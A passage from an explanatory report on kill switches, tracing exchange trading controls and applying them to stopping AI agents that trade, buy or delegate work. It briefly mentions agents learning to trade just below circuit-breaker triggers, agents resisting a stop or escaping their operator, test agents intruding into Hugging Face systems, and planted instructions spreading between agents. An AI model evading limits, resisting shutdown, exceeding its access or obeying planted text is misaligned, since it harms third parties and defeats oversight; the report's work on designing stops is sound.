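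The working group considered having an exchange confidentially tell the others when it stopped a firm. The group left the idea for further study, partly because not every firm belongs to every exchange. A warning would also come only after one exchange had noticed the fault, and in this example none would notice it.

The group also proposed studying a combined control at DTCC, whose subsidiary NSCC receives trades from all the American stock markets. But NSCC didn't receive all of them in time, because some firms offset trades against one another before reporting them, sometimes waiting until late in the day. NSCC had asked the SEC in 2006 for permission to require near-real-time reporting, and six years later the SEC was still reviewing the request. Panellists at the 2012 roundtable also called for such reporting. Even with it, NSCC would see only completed trades, not pending orders.

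Outside companies offered another way to cover several exchanges. According to GlobalCapital's *NYSE, CME Sign On To ‘Kill Switch’*, CME and the derivatives exchange NYSE Liffe joined a service from Traiana that let clearing firms halt or limit a client's trading if the client's computers malfunctioned or it exceeded its risk limits. A clearing firm could presumably use the service to control a client's trading on both exchanges from one place, but would still not see trades that the client cleared through other firms.

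The CFTC asked in 2013 whether a central hub that stored clients' credit limits could also contain a kill switch. FIA opposed relying on credit limits to catch a faulty algorithm, and preferred detailed checks at the trading firm, the clearing firm and the exchange. Its objection has some force, because an algorithm can disrupt a market long before it uses up a large firm's credit. But with separate checks, only the trading firm can see all of its trading. If its own monitoring fails, as Knight's did, the other parties may each see only a modest position and let it grow.

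## What do these arrangements imply for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or accounts, with little step-by-step human direction. A European firm whose agent trades on an exchange must have a kill switch, like any other algorithmic trading firm. A company whose agent buys parts or negotiates delivery dates with other companies' agents usually has no such duty, and stopping the agent may cancel much less than it would on an exchange.

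### AI that trades on exchanges

ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI, but RTS 6 applies whatever technology sets the details of an order. AI that sets them counts as an algorithm, even if a person approves each order before it leaves the firm. The rules don't apply if the AI only suggests an investment and a trader then places the order without an algorithm.

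Some firms use AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning and generative AI, to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm then acts on, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms, when they set their pre-trade controls, to consider the full range of possible signals and whether the technology that produces them is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A language model might read the same news story twice and recommend buying 1,000 shares the first time and 50,000 the second. The firm can't list every possible signal in advance, so its limits have to work for signals that nobody foresaw.

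Compliance staff must understand the firm's algorithms in general terms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This will be difficult for some firms, because British compliance staff already struggled to understand conventional algorithms. Without a full explanation of a faulty model, a firm can still stop it but will find it hard to judge whether it is safe to restart.

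ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested change applies especially to AI, because some models keep learning from new data. ESMA lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests. If a model retrains every night, each version may differ only slightly from the previous one, so the firm would do better to compare each new version with the last one it tested.

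The kill switch also has to work without waiting for the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that one academic system, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision. If a separate algorithm kept following the model's last instruction and bought $200,000 of contracts a second, it would buy $48 million in four minutes. The paper therefore recommends running its fast check outside the language model. Where several agents work together, it recommends that the agent responsible for risk outrank the others during a shock. Some of the academic designs it reviewed describe a cautious mode but have no automatic stop to enforce it.

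An agent that learns may also learn to avoid a fixed limit. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that agents may learn to trade just below a circuit breaker's trigger, or to profit from predictable price moves after a halt. It suggests triggers that also consider order flow, the supply of orders and signs of coordination between agents. Keeping the exact settings secret, as RTS 7 allows, would also help.

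*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes supervising AI in finance at four levels: a control module beside each model, controls across the firm, software agents hosted by the regulator, and independent auditors. The regulator's agents would watch for harmful patterns across the whole sector, which no single exchange or clearing firm can do. They might also react faster than human supervisors. But the proposal assigns them to monitoring, so the firm's own controls would presumably still carry out most shutdowns.

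### Does the AI Act require a stop button?

The EU's AI Act has its own rule on stopping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. If a trading system deals directly with people, the firm may have to tell them they are dealing with AI.

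A trading firm's duty to be able to stop its AI therefore comes from RTS 6, not from the AI Act's stop-button rule. Article 12 of RTS 6 covers cancelling orders, while the AI Act's rule covers halting the system. If legislators added trading to the Act's high-risk list, a firm would have to decide what a safe state is for an AI that has just bought 5,000 contracts. Halting the AI would leave the firm exposed to changes in the contracts' price, but the AI would have to keep trading to sell them.

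*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds the AI Act's requirement too vague on questions such as who may stop a system and who is accountable if nobody does. Perez, a law professor, examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume.

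An ordinary purchasing agent presumably falls outside the high-risk category too, and no equivalent of RTS 6 appears to apply to the company that runs it. The company can still build a kill switch voluntarily, and could use the exchange system as a starting point.

### Who plays which part?

The organisation that deploys an agent resembles the trading firm because it chooses the agent's task, gives it access to accounts and can switch it off. A marketplace or payment network resembles the trading venue because the agent's offers and payments pass through its systems and it can refuse them. Whoever guarantees the agent's obligations resembles the clearing firm. This might be an insurer or a payment company that promises to pay suppliers.

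The comparison works best where organisations have agreed on common rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, much as trading firms share an exchange. In the third, an open environment such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents, so there may be nobody to fill the exchange's role.

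In the second and third settings, an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation by itself. Reid and colleagues point out that it has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which work at human speed.

### A purchasing agent with three commitments

Suppose a water pump manufacturer uses an agent to buy materials. The agent misreads a stock file and tries to buy ten times what the manufacturer needs. A payment company has promised to pay the suppliers if the manufacturer doesn't. By the time an employee notices, the agent has made three commitments on three platforms, worth €190,000 in total.

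| Commitment | Manufacturer | Platform | Payment company | What stands after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A: an offer to buy €40,000 of steel, which no seller has accepted | Can withdraw it | Can remove it | Can refuse to guarantee it | Nothing |
| Platform B: an accepted €60,000 order for motors, with a 24-hour cancellation window | Can cancel it within 24 hours | Can cancel it within 24 hours, if its rules allow | Can refuse to guarantee further orders | Nothing, if someone cancels in time |
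| Platform C: a €90,000 contract for made-to-measure casings, which the supplier has started to make | Can ask the supplier to end it | Can block new contracts | Can refuse to guarantee further contracts | The whole contract |

If the manufacturer acts within 24 hours, it can get rid of €100,000 of the commitments and is left with €90,000. If it acts later, after the order for motors has become final, it is left with €150,000.

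Switching off the agent would not cancel any of these commitments. The offer on Platform A would stay open, and a seller could accept it an hour later. As with a trading algorithm, the company has to stop the agent and withdraw its offers separately.

The order for casings resembles a completed trade but is harder to reverse. A firm that has bought too many futures contracts can usually sell them within seconds, perhaps at a loss. Nobody else wants casings made to fit this company's pumps, so the company can only negotiate with the supplier.

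Cancellation also removes the part of each order that the company needed. If the company cancels all the motors, it has to buy a tenth of them again, perhaps at a higher price or with a later delivery date. An employee should therefore be able to keep buying manually while the agent is blocked, just as a trading firm needs another way to hedge while its kill switch is on.

No platform can see all three purchases. Platform A sees only an offer for €40,000 of steel, which may look normal. The payment company is better placed because it guarantees all three. Suppose it has set a limit of €150,000 and counts each commitment when the agent makes it. The first two add up to €100,000, so it would refuse the €90,000 contract for casings. If it counted only completed payments, the total would still be zero and the limit wouldn't block the contract. CME avoids this problem by including unexecuted orders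 when it calculates a firm's exposure.

### What exchanges have that agents often lack

Exchange kill switches depend on four conditions. The exchange has admitted each member and knows who it is. Every order carries an identifier. The exchange keeps all the unexecuted orders for a product in one book, and its rules specify when an order has become a trade.

Some marketplaces admit only users with a verified business account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that banks also have to identify their customers, but that no comparable system exists for agents that deal directly with each other. The paper proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions. An intermediary could hold this information and reveal it only when necessary, for example after a fraud. Without a lasting identity, an agent expelled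 from a platform could return under a new name.

The main objection to identity binding concerns privacy. Chan and colleagues accept that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that thieves might steal the identity data. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A platform could reasonably require it for a €90,000 contract but not for a question about opening hours.

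A service that finds an agent misbehaving can revoke its access token and block its internet address, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can still use other services. Similarly, a trading firm that one exchange has stopped can send its orders to another. If an agent carried the same identifier everywhere, a service could warn the others about it.

The identifier would have to distinguish one agent from its copies. A company might run the same model for 40 employees, each with different instructions, and only one copy might go wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an identifier for each "instance", meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user. The identifier could also link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. But a criminal could steal the identifier or use it to find valuable targets.

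A company that can't identify the users it has to stop may have to stop everyone. According to Perez, this happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A broker without tags on its orders would have the same problem.

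AI agents' commitments also have no equivalent of an exchange's order book. A kill switch can cancel thousands of orders with one instruction because the exchange already has a list of them. A manufacturer's purchasing agent, however, might make an offer on a marketplace, agree a price by email and ask another company's agent to book a lorry. The manufacturer would have to list these commitments itself, for example by blocking each one until the agent has recorded it.

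### When is a commitment final?

The line between an offer and a binding commitment is less clear in agents' messages than in exchange orders. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations' agents may use the same word differently, even in a standard message. One agent might use "authorised" to mean its company has approved a price, while the other takes it to mean the company has placed an order. The first company would think it could still withdraw, and the second would start production. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on the meaning of terms like "place order" before their agents start dealing.

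A cancellation window gives the buyer some time to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent makes unwanted commitments at a steady rate and the company can cancel each one for a fixed time afterwards. If the company cancels everything it can as soon as it stops the agent, then:

commitments that stand = rate × (time until the stop − cancellation window)

If the window is longer than the time until the stop, the company can cancel every commitment. For example, if an agent commits €5,000 an hour and the company stops it after 30 hours, it has committed €150,000. With a 24-hour window, only the commitments from the first 6 hours stand, worth €30,000. If the company had stopped the agent 6 hours earlier, it could have cancelled everything. On an exchange, the firm would own whatever it had bought, however quickly it reacted.

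The supplier bears much of the cost of this protection. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist such "rollbacks" because demand would be harder to predict. Buyers might also supervise their agents less carefully if they could easily undo mistakes, and developers might build weaker controls. A possible remedy is to make the buyer pay a premium or part of the loss. A pump maker that had to pay 10% of each cancelled order would still have a reason to watch its agent.

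Some actions have no practical remedy. A company can't unsend confidential designs once another company's agent has read them, and a refund doesn't undo an injury caused by a robot. Reid and colleagues recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions before the agent commits to them. This approval serves the same purpose as a pre-trade control, but it matters more for these transactions than on an exchange because there may be nothing left to cancel afterwards.

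Making some commitments hard to undo can also be useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that other parties may trust an agent's promise only to the extent that a human can't intervene to break it. For example, a supplier may refuse to start work if it knows the buyer can cancel at any moment. But a promise that nobody can cancel is dangerous if the agent made it by mistake. Exchanges let traders cancel an order until it trades, and agent platforms could likewise set a clear point at which each commitment becomes final.

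### Who would hold the stop?

Chan and colleagues would divide control of an agent between its user and the services it visits. The user, or a manager at the user's company, would have an "oversight layer" that flags doubtful actions and lets them reject an action or correct the agent. Each online service could have a separate channel for agents, which it could close during an incident while human customers kept using the service. This would be like an exchange blocking all algorithmic orders but still accepting orders that traders enter by hand.

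A channel of this kind would be useful against faults that spread from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in text that agents would read. An agent that obeys such instructions may pass them on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which a single image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in 20 steps. Stopping the first agent would do little by then, so the service would have to close the channel and remove the message.

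If the oversight layer flags too many actions, people may approve them without looking, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. People may also trust the machine too much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 after its operators, who had a minute to override it, decided to trust it.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes relying more on automatic controls. AI overseers would monitor a market for agents, and automated systems would freeze suspicious accounts or transactions. Only the hardest cases would go to human experts. Regulators could also revoke an agent's credentials, the digital certificates that show what it is allowed to do. The case for automation, as on an exchange, is speed, since an agent can make thousands of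 decisions before a person reads the first alert.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further by proposing a staged response. The first stage would slow particular agents or charge them more for each transaction, and a later one would, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. The paper calls these measures circuit breakers, even those that affect only particular agents. Authorised overseers could also stop an individual agent. They would need a reliable record of any work the agent had passed to others, since that work could otherwise continue. After a halt, full activity could resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

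These proposals give a lot of power to whoever runs the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that a company, or even a group of agents, could take control of the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them against others. For instance, a marketplace that also sold goods could freeze a rival's purchasing agent just before a sale. An exchange might misuse its power too, but a regulator supervises it, and it has to publish its policies if it operates in the EU. An agent platform may have no regulator and no duty to publish its policies.

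Revoking credentials works only if the organisation that issues them does its job. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. If platforms admitted agents because they held similar certificates, they might let in the agents most likely to need stopping.

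The guarantor has a smaller role in these proposals than a clearing firm has on an exchange. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, agents would deposit a stake before taking on important tasks and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently. Insurers could charge risky agents more, or keep them out of the market by refusing to cover them. But the paper does not specifically give insurers the power to stop an agent that is already working. Clearing firms have that power on CME Globex, and a payment company that guarantees an agent's purchases would probably want it too, to limit its losses.

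*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators in safety-critical areas could require pauses in the interactions between systems, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold, and limits on the number of agents that interact. It cites the 2010 flash crash, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and a temporary halt in trading followed. A pause gives people time to look for the cause of a problem, but like any circuit breaker it also stops agents that are working properly.

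Many of these measures need wide adoption. An identifier, for example, is useless on a platform that doesn't recognise it. But Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks can help even if few organisations use them. A company worried about its purchasing agent could therefore start with its own controls and choose suppliers that offer a cancellation window, without waiting for a common standard.

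### Stopping work that the agent has passed on

A trading firm's algorithm normally sends orders, which can only trade or wait, but a purchasing agent may hand tasks to other agents, which can make further commitments. Suppose the pump maker's agent has asked a logistics company's agent to arrange transport for the steel, and that agent has asked a third to reserve storage. If the pump maker switches off its own agent, the other two may carry on.

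*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch" for this problem. The organisation that an agent represents would withdraw the agent's authority, which would invalidate every credential derived from that authority, including those of sub-agents. The stop would not depend entirely on the agent's cooperation, which matters if the agent resists or its copies are hard to find. Technical controls outside the agent could then enforce the withdrawal.

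The proposal depends on other parties checking the credentials before they act. A storage company that checks only once a day might accept a reservation from an agent that lost its authority hours earlier. The company could then argue that the agent still appeared to be acting for the pump maker, and a court might agree. Revocation also doesn't cancel commitments that were already binding.

Cancelling everything further down the chain can interrupt work for other organisations. The logistics company's agent may also be working for a furniture maker, which has no reason to stop it. *VERA* (2026) sets out requirements for a more selective method, in which an organisation would withdraw one delegation and any agent with another valid authorisation would stay active. An agent with no valid authorisations left would have to stop, even if different organisations had withdrawn them.

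This makes simultaneous withdrawals tricky. If only the pump maker or only the furniture maker withdraws, the logistics agent keeps working for the other. A system that checks each withdrawal separately would therefore keep the agent active even if both companies withdrew and it had no authority left. The system has to work out the combined effect of the withdrawals.

Under *VERA*'s rule, an agent stays active as long as any party's authorisation is valid, whereas on CME Globex any one party's kill is enough to keep a connection blocked. *VERA*'s rule suits a customer that no longer needs an agent, which should be able to withdraw without stopping the agent's work for others. But if the agent has a fault that endangers everyone, the CME rule is more suitable, because one remaining customer shouldn't be able to keep the agent running. Agents that work for several organisations would probably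 need both a way for each organisation to withdraw its authorisation and a separate stop that overrides every authorisation.

### Noticing a fault and being able to stop it

The organisation that notices a problem may not be the one that can stop its source. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents themselves, took another four days to trace the intrusion to them.

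An exchange that shuts out a faulty algorithm knows which member sent the orders and whom to call there. For services to know the same about an AI agent, the agent would need a shared identifier and an emergency contact. But an agent that had escaped its operator's control might not present its identifier, so services would still need their own defences against unidentified agents.

Perez also looked for stops in about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents left in the analysis, roughly 80% involved no stop. This figure probably overstates how often stopping fails because, as with trading kill switches, early stops attract fewer reports.

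Perez analysed cases where someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In cases of economic and informational harm, they mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to intervene, while in cases involving AI agents they mostly lacked the technical means. Giving a regulator the right to order an AI agent stopped would therefore achieve little unless someone had first built a way to stop it.

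Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, and emergency powers to order a halt in the infrastructure agents run on. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide. In the pump maker's case, the company, each platform and the payment company could all have a switch. They would still have to settle who may switch the agent back on. If they all followed CME's approach, the agent could buy nothing until each of them had agreed.
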